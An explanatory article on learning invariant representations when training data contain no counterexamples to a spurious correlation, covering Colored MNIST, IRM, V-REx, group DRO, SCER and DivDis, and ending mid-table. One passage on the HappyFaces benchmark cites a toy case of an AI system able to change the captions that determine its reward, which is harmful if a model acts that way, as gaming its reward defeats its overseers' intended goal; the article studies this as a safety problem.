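# Pretraining for invariant representations when training data contain no counterexamples to a spurious correlation

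## When the wrong feature always agrees with the label

A machine-learning classifier learns to assign labels, such as "cow" or "camel", to inputs such as photographs by training on examples that people have already labelled. Sometimes a property that should not decide the label is correlated with it in those examples, which researchers call a spurious correlation. In the standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A network can therefore keep its training error low by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

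Many remedies for spurious correlations find counterexamples in the training data, such as photographs of cows on sand, and give them more weight. When there are no counterexamples, the animal and the landscape predict the label equally well, and there is nothing to reweight. One proposed solution is to pretrain a network on a related task whose data do expose the misleading property, then reuse it on the original task. This can only help if the network brings in information that the original task's data lack, so evaluating such a proposal requires knowing where that information came from.

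### A grid with two empty cells

Suppose the inputs are handwritten zeros and ones in green or red ink, and the task is to name the digit. In the training set every zero is green and every one is red. This is a simplified form of Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made by tinting a standard collection of handwritten digits. (In their version the colour disagreed with the label in 20% of one batch of training images and 10% of the other.) Shape is the core feature here, the property that the label should track, and colour is the spurious feature. Two shapes and two colours give four combinations:

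| | Green ink | Red ink |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (label 0) | 500 images | none |
| One (label 1) | none | 500 images |

A counterexample is a labelled training image from one of the empty cells, such as a red zero with the label 0. Its colour points to the wrong label. Training data without counterexamples are fully confounded and fill only the diagonal of the grid. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use diagonal data to describe a problem they call cross-bias generalisation, in which the trained classifier is given new combinations of features that each appeared in training. Blue digits would pose a different problem, since no training image is blue.

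Real data collection can produce the same pattern if the sick patients come from one clinic and the healthy ones from another. In *SpurBreast*, Won (2025) deliberately built such a split from breast MRI scans, taking all the tumour-positive images from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-negative ones from Asian patients.

Benchmarks more often include some counterexamples. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tied the spurious feature to the class in 98% of the training images of two data sets, leaving 2% as counterexamples. Going from a few counterexamples to none makes a large difference. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used surface texture as the spurious feature in a ten-class digit task and measured accuracy on images whose texture and shape disagreed. Accuracy was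 55.1% when texture matched the class in 10% of training images (the rate expected by chance with ten classes), 37.5% when it matched in 75%, and 0.5% when it matched in all.

### Encoders, heads and groups

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the head, a small classifier, predicts the label from that list. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to minimise the average error over the training examples. Pretraining produces the encoder in a separate, earlier stage.

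Average accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on one kind of image. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the digit example, the groups are the four cells of the grid. On Waterbirds, the paper's dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land.

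An environment is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. The strength of the spurious correlation may differ between environments, and several methods depend on that difference.

### Why the examples cannot settle the question

Let $s(x)$ be the shape of image $x$ and $c(x)$ its colour, with 0 for a zero or for green and 1 for a one or for red. On every diagonal example $s(x) = c(x) = y$, where $y$ is the label. A classifier that outputs $s(x)$ and one that outputs $c(x)$ therefore give the same output on every training image and incur the same loss, whatever the loss function. Averaging the losses does not separate the two classifiers, and neither does reweighting the images or taking the worse loss of the two groups that have any members. Holding out images for validation does not help either, because they also lie on the diagonal.

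The same cards could instead be sorted by ink colour, with the 1,000 images labelled 0 for green and 1 for red. Every label would be the same as before, so a training procedure that receives only these input-label pairs must return the same classifier for both tasks (or, if it involves chance, the same odds of each classifier). But the right answer for a red zero is 0 when sorting by digit and 1 when sorting by colour, so whatever the classifier outputs for that image is right for one task and wrong for the other. On images from the two empty cells, its accuracy at naming digits and its accuracy at naming colours must therefore add up to 100%, and no change to the training procedure can raise both.

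*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) makes this point about methods that learn to ignore colour in Colored MNIST without outside information. If the task were to predict colour instead, those methods would produce the same colour-blind classifier, which would fail.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares such cases to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. In the digit example, suppose the classifier predicts $a \cdot s(x) + b \cdot c(x)$, where $s$ is the shape feature and $c$ is the colour feature. Any $a$ and $b$ give the required output of 0 on green 0s, so the only constraint comes from red 1s, which require $a + b = 1$. The shape rule ($a = 1, b = 0$) and the colour rule ($a = 0, b = 1$) both satisfy this equation, and so does $a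 = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which outputs ½ on every red 0. A single red 0 labelled 0 adds the equation $b = 0$, which leaves only the shape rule.

That result requires noiseless labels. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) considered labels that agree with shape 75% of the time and with colour 85% of the time, so images with conflicting features are common. They described two cases that produce these frequencies. In the first, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments makes the two cases impossible to tell apart from the input-label pairs. Lin and colleagues proved that an indistinguishable alternative of this kind exists for a broad class of data.

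In an experiment that made this swap, a method that guesses the environments from pooled data scored 67.2% on test images when shape was the intended feature and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1% in the same two cases. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 66.4% and 84.7%. It did well in both cases because it was given the true environments, whereas the pooled data were consistent with either feature being the intended one.

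### What ten counterexamples change

Assume again that the labels are noiseless, and that the shape classifier and the colour classifier each give 99% probability to the label it predicts. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the true label. We then replace ten of the 1,000 diagonal images with counterexamples, five red 0s and five green 1s, and test on a balanced set with 250 images in each cell.

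| | Shape classifier | Colour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 diagonal images | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss on them | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Errors on 990 diagonal images and 10 counterexamples | 0 | 10 |
| Average loss on them | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Accuracy on the balanced test set | 100% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy on the balanced test set | 100% | 0% |

The colour classifier's loss is about 4.6 on each counterexample and 0.01 on each image it gets right, so ten counterexamples are enough to raise its average loss more than fivefold, to 0.056. Changing its confidence cannot lower that average, because 99% already matches how often it is right. The shape classifier's average loss can get arbitrarily close to zero.

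The 50% looks like guessing, but it is the average of two groups at 100% and two groups at 0%. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) builds the same split into its formal set-up, where the fully spurious predictor is always right on the majority group and always wrong on the minority group. Trained networks come close to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an average across groups of about 50% with a worst group near 0%, even though the training data there did contain some minority images. (With ten digits and ten colours the colour classifier would score 10% on a balanced test.)

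So ten counterexamples make shape the better rule, but they don't force a network to learn it. A large network can use colour for 990 images and memorise the other ten. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds that classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare group, but misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group.

### Two meanings of "invariant"

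Much of the research on this problem looks for something "invariant", but the word has two meanings, and when the data are fully confounded, a representation can be invariant in one sense and far from it in the other.

In the first meaning, a representation is invariant if it stays the same when the spurious feature changes and the core feature does not. For example, the encoder returns the same list of numbers for a green zero and for the same zero recoloured red. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the matching property for a whole predictor $f$ as $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if the irrelevant property had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Any colour information left in a representation meant to be invariant is a leak. With tinted digits, one can look for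 a leak by recolouring the image and checking whether the representation changes. Film reviews can't be tested this way, because nobody has the version that the same reviewer would have written about another genre. Veitch and colleagues show that ordinary data can still be used to check some necessary consequences of invariance, but not invariance itself.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the second meaning. An encoder qualifies if the same head on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label of images with a given representation is the same in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also calls such an encoder an invariant representation, which is how the two meanings get confused.

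An encoder that records only the thickness of the pen stroke ignores colour, so it passes the first test. It fails the second if thick strokes go with 1s in the images from one school and with 0s in those from another, because no single head works best for both schools. The reverse case, which matters more here, is an encoder that records only colour. If every 0 is green and every 1 is red in both of two environments, the best head is the same in both, so the encoder counts as invariant under the second test. To exclude it, the strength of the correlation has to differ between environments, which means at least one environment must contain counterexamples.

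The first meaning is more useful for reusing an encoder, because a new task requires a new head and the quality of the old one no longer matters.

### Spurious for what purpose

Colour is spurious if the task is to name the digit, but it is the core feature if the task is to sort by ink, so the images alone don't determine whether it is spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, complain that the term has no coherent meaning in standard statistics. They define it causally instead, calling an association spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from any causal effect. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

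Most researchers seem to be less strict. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. The criteria were instead whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a person would use it, or whether it was socially harmful. These criteria can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the link between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistician's sense, but someone could still predict tides from it fairly well. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge what counts as spurious for a particular use. This seems right, and it fits the swap argument, because the purpose of a classifier depends on the people who want it, and a diagonal data set does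 not record that purpose.

### Where the missing information can come from

Mucsányi and colleagues liken the development of a classifier to a closed system, in which all information comes from the data, annotations, expertise and the method's built-in tendencies. They write that when a paper claims a method can generalise from diagonal data alone, where the spurious feature always agrees with the label, the method usually relies on an unstated source of information.

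Other labelled tasks may help. Bao and colleagues note that background misleads a classifier of sheep and antelopes in much the same way as a classifier of cows and camels, so a model can learn from a task with several environments what to ignore in a task with only one. This assumes that the same feature is spurious in both tasks. An encoder trained to distinguish twos from threes in random colours would help distinguish zeros from ones by shape, but would be a poor starting point for sorting them by colour.

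Unlabelled images of red 0s and green 1s show that shape and colour can separate, but not which of them the label follows. The images are the same for both tasks, so the swap argument applies again. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) therefore uses two stages. The method first trains several heads that fit the labelled data but give differing predictions on the unlabelled data, then uses extra information to choose among them. In the cow and camel case, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose.

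A person can also supply the extra information by telling the developers to disregard the ink. Lee and colleagues suggest having someone look at which regions of the image each head relies on and pick the sensible head. Pairs of inputs can provide similar information in a form that a training procedure can use directly. For example, two images that differ only in colour can be marked as sharing a label. Kaushik and colleagues instead used pairs with different labels. They had people revise texts only as much as needed to make a different label correct. Classifiers trained on the originals and revisions together relied less on incidental cues such as mentions of a film's genre.

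If none of these is available, the training procedure's inductive bias determines which feature the classifier uses. Training on diagonal data always produces some classifier, and *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found a consistent order of preference among features across three types of network, with colour strongly preferred. A procedure biased towards shape would solve the digit problem, but only by luck, since the data give no reason to prefer shape to colour.

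Pretraining can bring in several of these ingredients at once, because a pretrained encoder is shaped by all of its own training data. Tuning can also bring in counterexamples, which is easier to overlook. A researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best on balanced test images has used labelled counterexamples, even if the training set contained none.

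## Coloured digits and the limits of invariance methods

Some methods try to make a network ignore a misleading feature without pretraining, using only the task's data. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with Colored MNIST. Researchers have tested many later methods on the same digits, where the correlation between colour and label is strong but has exceptions, and varies between environments. The methods depend on the exceptions and the variation, and they all fail when the correlation is perfect.

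### The 2019 experiment

In the published dataset, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and images of the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They chose each image's colour by copying its resulting label and flipping the copy with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. They coloured the image red if the final copy was 1 and green if it was 0.

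Shape therefore agrees with the label in 75% of both training and test images. Colour agrees with it in 85% of training images but only 10% of test images, so a network that minimises its training error will mostly rely on colour and do worse than chance on the test set. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
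| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour, but its training data included about 7,500 counterexamples. *Fishr* (2021), which describes the original settings, states that a batch of 25,000 images was half the training set. With two environments of that size, colour indicated the wrong label in about 5,000 images of one and 2,500 of the other.

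### Four ways to discourage the colour rule

Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ the encoder and $w$ the head. IRM looks for an encoder for which a single head is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint contains a training problem of its own, which makes this version hard to optimise. Arjovsky and colleagues instead let $\Phi$ produce the final score, multiplied it by a dummy head fixed at $w = 1$, and added a penalty on the gradient:

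$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \right].$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss in one environment would change if all the scores grew or shrank slightly. If it is not zero, a different head would have a lower loss in that environment.

Suppose a classifier uses only colour and gives probability $p$ to the label associated with the image's colour, so that its score is $\pm a$ with $a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose also that this label is correct for a fraction $q_e$ of the images in environment $e$. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is $a(p - q_e)$, which is zero only if the classifier's confidence equals its accuracy ($p = q_e$) or it is indifferent between the labels ($a = 0$). A colour rule with 85% confidence is overconfident where the colour's label is correct 80% of the time and underconfident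 where it is correct 90% of the time. No level of confidence fits both environments for a colour rule, but 75% confidence fits both for a shape rule.

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises differences between the losses themselves:

$$\min_f \; \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f).$$

A large $\beta$ can make it worthwhile to do worse in the easier environment so that the losses come out equal.

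Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group. With $R_g$ for the average loss in group $g$ and weights $q_g$ that add up to one, it solves

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(f) = \min_f \max_g R_g(f).$$

In practice, training raises the weight of a group when its loss is high. The groups are usually the four combinations of label and colour.

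The table applies these criteria to the two rules on the published training data.

| | Colour rule, 85% confident | Shape rule, 75% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where colour is right 80% of the time | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Loss where colour is right 90% of the time | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| IRM penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.015 | 0 |
| V-REx variance, before multiplying by $\beta$ | 0.0075 | 0 |
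| Loss in the worst group of label and colour | 1.897 | 0.562 |

Ordinary training favours the colour rule, which has the lower loss in both environments. The IRM and V-REx penalties are small, so they need large multipliers; Arjovsky and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of about 91,000. Group DRO needs no multiplier, because the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the four groups.

The choice of groups matters a lot. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also tried worst-case training with the two environments as the groups, and test accuracy was only 22.3%. Accuracy was low because even in the environment where the colour rule does worse, its loss is lower than the shape rule's (first row of the table).

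The fourth approach is to remove colour from the representation. One way is to train a second network $v$, called an adversary, to guess the colour from the representation, while training the encoder to make those guesses fail:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \max_{v} \; R(w \circ \Phi) - \mu \, R_{\text{colour}}(v \circ \Phi),$$

where $R_{\text{colour}}$ is the adversary's loss. Distribution matching does without an adversary and directly penalises the distance between the outputs for green images and those for red ones. Veitch and colleagues measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions. For a colour $Z$ and a label $Y$, their two penalties are

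$$\text{marginal:} \quad \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\, P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional:} \quad \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\, P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big).$$

The marginal penalty is a poor fit for Colored MNIST. Shape and colour are both correlated with the label, and so with each other; they indicate the same label in 67.5% of training images. A classifier that uses only shape therefore gives different outputs for red and green images on average, which increases its marginal penalty. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent, so the conditional penalty for this classifier is zero.

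Veitch and colleagues derive the right penalty from the causal structure of the data. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the text of the review, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the conditional version. If the input causes the label, and only a common cause links the label to the spurious feature, it must satisfy the marginal version. To test this, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews to carry a spurious signal, then switched the signal and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The rating changed in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty, which matched the causal structure, and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. In another experiment on real product categories, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the irrelevant feature.

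Other methods match distributions between environments instead of between colours. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that matching distributions separately for each label could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, although it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

### Later comparisons

IRM's 66.9% depended on well-chosen settings, which *Fishr* traces to a random search over 50 trials. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original code worked only if the penalty jumped to its full weight after roughly 200 to 300 training steps. Adding batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's internal values, made it more reliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the gradient penalty failed on variants of the digits, most clearly where colour was the stable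 feature and shape the unstable one.

V-REx reached 68.7% with the same settings as IRM, but the paper marks such results as tuned on the test set. The paper also reports results for V-REx in DomainBed, a benchmark suite that holds out one environment at a time, with settings chosen on validation images from the remaining environments. The DomainBed results for ordinary training and IRM come from earlier work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created the suite. The averages were 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx.

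An average of 52% can combine two good results with one very bad one. In a similar comparison, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports 73.1%, 73.2% and 10.0% for group DRO, depending on which environment was held out. When one of the two original training environments is held out, the training data include the environment with reversed colours. Colour is then right only about half the time across the pooled images, and shape is the better predictor. When the reversed environment is held out, colour is right 85% of the time in training, and a network that relies on colour will score 10% on the test.

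IRM has not done well in other recent comparisons either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports averages of 36.7% for ordinary training, 36.8% for group DRO and 40.3% for IRM. A method that used a learned model to recolour the digits reached 68.5%. This is unsurprising, since recolouring a digit without changing its label directly produces a counterexample. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), IRM scored 21.3% on reversed colours and ordinary training scored 27.2%, with large variation between runs. The best method reached 45.2%, which is still below chance.

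Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, did find that IRM had an advantage of three points with 500 training images and one point with 2,000. Their labels must have been cleaner than the original ones, because a network trained on grey images reached 93%, well above the original ceiling of 75%. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, report that no method dominates across benchmarks and that a method that works in one setting often does worse than ordinary training in another. So IRM does not reliably beat ordinary training even on the dataset designed to show its benefits, which contains many counterexamples.

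### When every colour matches its label

Now suppose that colour matches the label in every image of every environment, and that the label noise is removed. If the noise stayed, colour would agree with the label and shape would disagree in a quarter of the images, which would be evidence in favour of colour. Without the noise, shape and colour predict the label equally well.

For IRM, $q_e$ is now 1 in every environment. The gradient for the colour rule is $a(p - 1)$ and its loss is $-\ln p$, and both approach zero as the confidence $p$ approaches 1. The colour rule therefore counts as invariant without losing accuracy. The shape rule gives the same output as the colour rule on every training image, so no value of $\lambda$ can separate them. V-REx also fails, because in this limit both rules have zero loss in every environment and therefore zero variance across environments.

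An experiment in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) seems to come close to this case. The digits with each label had two possible colours, but only one in each of the four environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, a rule that predicted the label from colour alone would have had zero loss in all four environments. It would also have had zero loss in the paper's second arrangement, where each label's two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM gave no improvement there either.

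Group DRO fails because two of its four groups are empty and add no loss, and the colour rule has zero loss in the other two. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists group DRO among the methods that cannot be applied when the correlation equals 1.

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which presents their own method, SCER, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) raised the correlation in coloured digits step by step and recorded worst-group accuracy.

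| Correlation | Ordinary training | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |

Group DRO performs well until counterexamples become very rare. SCER's performance declines less, but the method would fail if the correlation between colour and label reached 100%. It estimates the effect of colour by comparing the average representations of images with the same label and different colours, and the effect of the label by comparing those of images with the same colour and different labels. Fully confounded data contain neither kind of pair.

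Park and colleagues also removed one of the two minority groups completely. SCER still reached 59.6% accuracy in the worst group, against 44.1% for group DRO and 9.7% for ordinary training. That result is encouraging, but the other minority group still made up 10% of the training images. In those images, colour disagrees with the label, so a method can apply what it learns from them to the missing group.

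Removing colour fails in two opposite ways, depending on whether the method takes the label into account. With perfect correlation, colour and label are the same variable in the training data. The marginal version, which ignores the label, requires the representation to have the same distribution for green and red images, so it must also have the same distribution for labels 0 and 1. No head can do better than 50% on balanced classes using such a representation. An encoder that records only shape violates the requirement as badly as one that records only colour, because an adversary can predict the colour from the shape. Lowering $\mu$ lets the representation keep some information about the label, but doesn't make that information come from shape.

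Every classifier satisfies the conditional version, including the colour rule, because the label determines the colour. Every image with the label 0 is green, for example, so there are no red images with that label to compare with. Matching environments for each label separately also allows the colour rule, because an encoder that records only colour gives the same output for all images with a given label in every environment.

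A theorem by Veitch and colleagues gives conditions under which the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss over a family of test distributions. One condition, called overlap, is that any value of the spurious feature that occurs with one label must also occur with another. In Colored MNIST, this means that some green images must have the label 1 and some red images the label 0. Their method doesn't need several environments, but the theorem's guarantee depends on having these counterexamples.

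### Choosing settings without counterexamples

All these methods have settings such as $\lambda$, $\beta$, the learning rate and when to stop. The usual procedure is to train with several combinations and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images. This works badly even on the published Colored MNIST if those images come from the same source as the training set. The colour rule scores 85% on them and the shape rule 75%, so the procedure tends to reject the settings that made the network ignore colour.

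In *Moment Alignment* (2025), choosing settings on images from the test environment instead of the training environments raised group DRO's average from 51.9% to 59.6% and ordinary training's from 51.7% to 54.5%.

With fully confounded data, the validation set has the same empty groups as the training set, so both rules score 100% on it, even in the worst group. A handful of counterexamples helps only slightly. Delzer and Bender used 200 validation images, with two in each minority group in the symmetric version of their data. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they concluded that having so few samples made model selection unreliable.

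Tuning on the test set avoids the problem by supplying the missing information. Picking the best of 50 runs by test accuracy can convey up to $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits about the test set, and choosing between shape and colour takes only one bit. Successful runs can also be rare. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried 340 random combinations of settings on variants of the digits in which the environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. Where these differences were large, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in 4.4% of runs for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades. Without counterexamples, a researcher could not identify those runs.

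### How different the environments must be

Counterexamples alone are not enough for IRM and V-REx. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both environments. A tenth of the images are then counterexamples, so all four groups have members and group DRO can still work. But the colour rule has the same loss in both environments, and a head with 90% confidence is optimal in both, so the rule counts as invariant under IRM and V-REx. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every group of training data, the optimal solution under the invariance constraint uses it.

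For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that more than $d - r + d/r$ environments are sufficient, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation (roughly, the number of independent features it keeps). With ten dimensions and a rank of five, that means at least eight environments. The environments must also differ enough that none is redundant, so two random halves of one dataset would not qualify. They call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were enough in their digit experiment.

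Zhou and colleagues put more weight on how much the environments differ. In their linear model, the spurious features in environment $e$ are $X_{\text{sp}} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise and $\mu^{(e)}$ sets the strength of the correlation. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified from any amount of data. If it varies enough in every direction, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

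$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ a measure of how far the correlations differ. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data requirement. In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method identified correctly from 20% to 100%.

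Their digit experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% when the environments had equal correlations to 84% when they differed strongly, while ordinary training rose from 54% to 76%. IRM's seven-point lead when the correlations were equal can't have come from differences between them. It may be a side effect of how the penalty changes training.

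Even when data contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, finding it may be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem, that in some cases an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm would. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. More computing power could in principle close that gap, but it would not help with fully confounded data.

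Counterfactual knowledge distillation is the only method in Delzer and Bender's comparison that can be applied when the correlation is 100%. It generates altered images that flip the classifier's decision, such as a green 0 turned red. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The method can therefore add examples to the empty groups, but it depends on the teacher for their labels.

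## Smiling faces with captions and the use of unlabelled images

Unlabelled images can show that the core and spurious features do not always occur together, but a person still has to specify which feature should determine the label. Aligned AI, an AI safety company, built the HappyFaces benchmark to test how well algorithms can use such images to distinguish two features.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

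Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled set, the word always matches the face.

| | Labelled set | Unlabelled set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | yes | yes | 25% |
| Not smiling, SAD | yes | yes | 25% |
| Smiling, SAD | none | some | 25% |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | none | some | 25% |

Images in the bottom two rows are cross images, and their share of the unlabelled set is the mix rate. The algorithm receives no indication of which unlabelled images are cross images. It has to produce two classifiers from the two training sets, one for expressions and one for captions. It doesn't have to determine whether the labels were meant to describe expressions or captions.

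The score is the accuracy of the two classifiers, averaged over the four combinations. A score of 0.75 means very little, because the classifiers can reach it without separating the two features. If both are right whenever face and caption match and at chance otherwise, they get 100% on half the validation images and 50% on the rest. If both rely only on the caption, they also average 75%, since the caption classifier is always right and the face classifier is right half the time.

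The benchmark measures performance in two ways. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The other is the area under the curve of score against mix rate, from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1. Aligned AI compared an existing method, DivDis, with two versions of its own method. The best reported results were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an area of 0.903. If the classifiers made no mistakes on matching images, a score of 0.925 would correspond to 85% accuracy on cross images.

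The benchmark came out of work on concept extrapolation, which the post sequence *Concept Extrapolation* defines as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes the faces as a toy version of an AI system whose reward depends on images labelled happy or sad, and which later gains the ability to change the captions. The system's past rewards then fit two different goals.

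### Training heads to differ

DivDis is short for Diversify and Disambiguate, the two-stage method of Lee and colleagues. It puts several heads, usually two, on one shared encoder. Every head must predict the labels of the labelled images, so on HappyFaces a head can read the face, the caption or some blend of the two. On the unlabelled images, the method penalises pairs of heads for the mutual information between their predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The whole training objective is

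$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big),$$

where $L(f_i)$ is the usual loss of head $i$ on the labelled images and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled ones.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. As Lee and colleagues point out, a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature. A mutual information penalty is as high for total disagreement as for total agreement, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's.

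The last term compares each head's overall mix of predictions with an expected mix $p(y)$, often the mix of labels in the training set. This rules out some unhelpful solutions, such as a head that predicts "happy" if either the face or the caption is happy. That head would fit every labelled image, but if all four combinations of face and caption are equally common, it would predict "happy" for 75% of the images, and the last term would penalise it.

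In the second stage, the method picks the few images on which the heads differ most, someone labels them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. If one head classifies by face and the other by caption, a single label on a smiling face captioned SAD is enough. Labelling images at random is less efficient because the heads agree on most images whose face and caption match. At a mix rate of 10%, nine in ten random labels wouldn't help to choose between them.

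### Standard benchmarks without their exceptions

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on fully confounded data by deleting the minority groups from the labelled training sets of three standard benchmarks. Waterbirds then had only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They built several tasks from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In the first, the label was whether the person's mouth was slightly open and the spurious feature was lipstick. In the second, the label was whether the person was attractive and the spurious feature was a smile. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "never", which are correlated with contradiction.

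The unlabelled images and sentences came from the original validation sets, which kept all their groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy. JTT gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong.

| | Guessing | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
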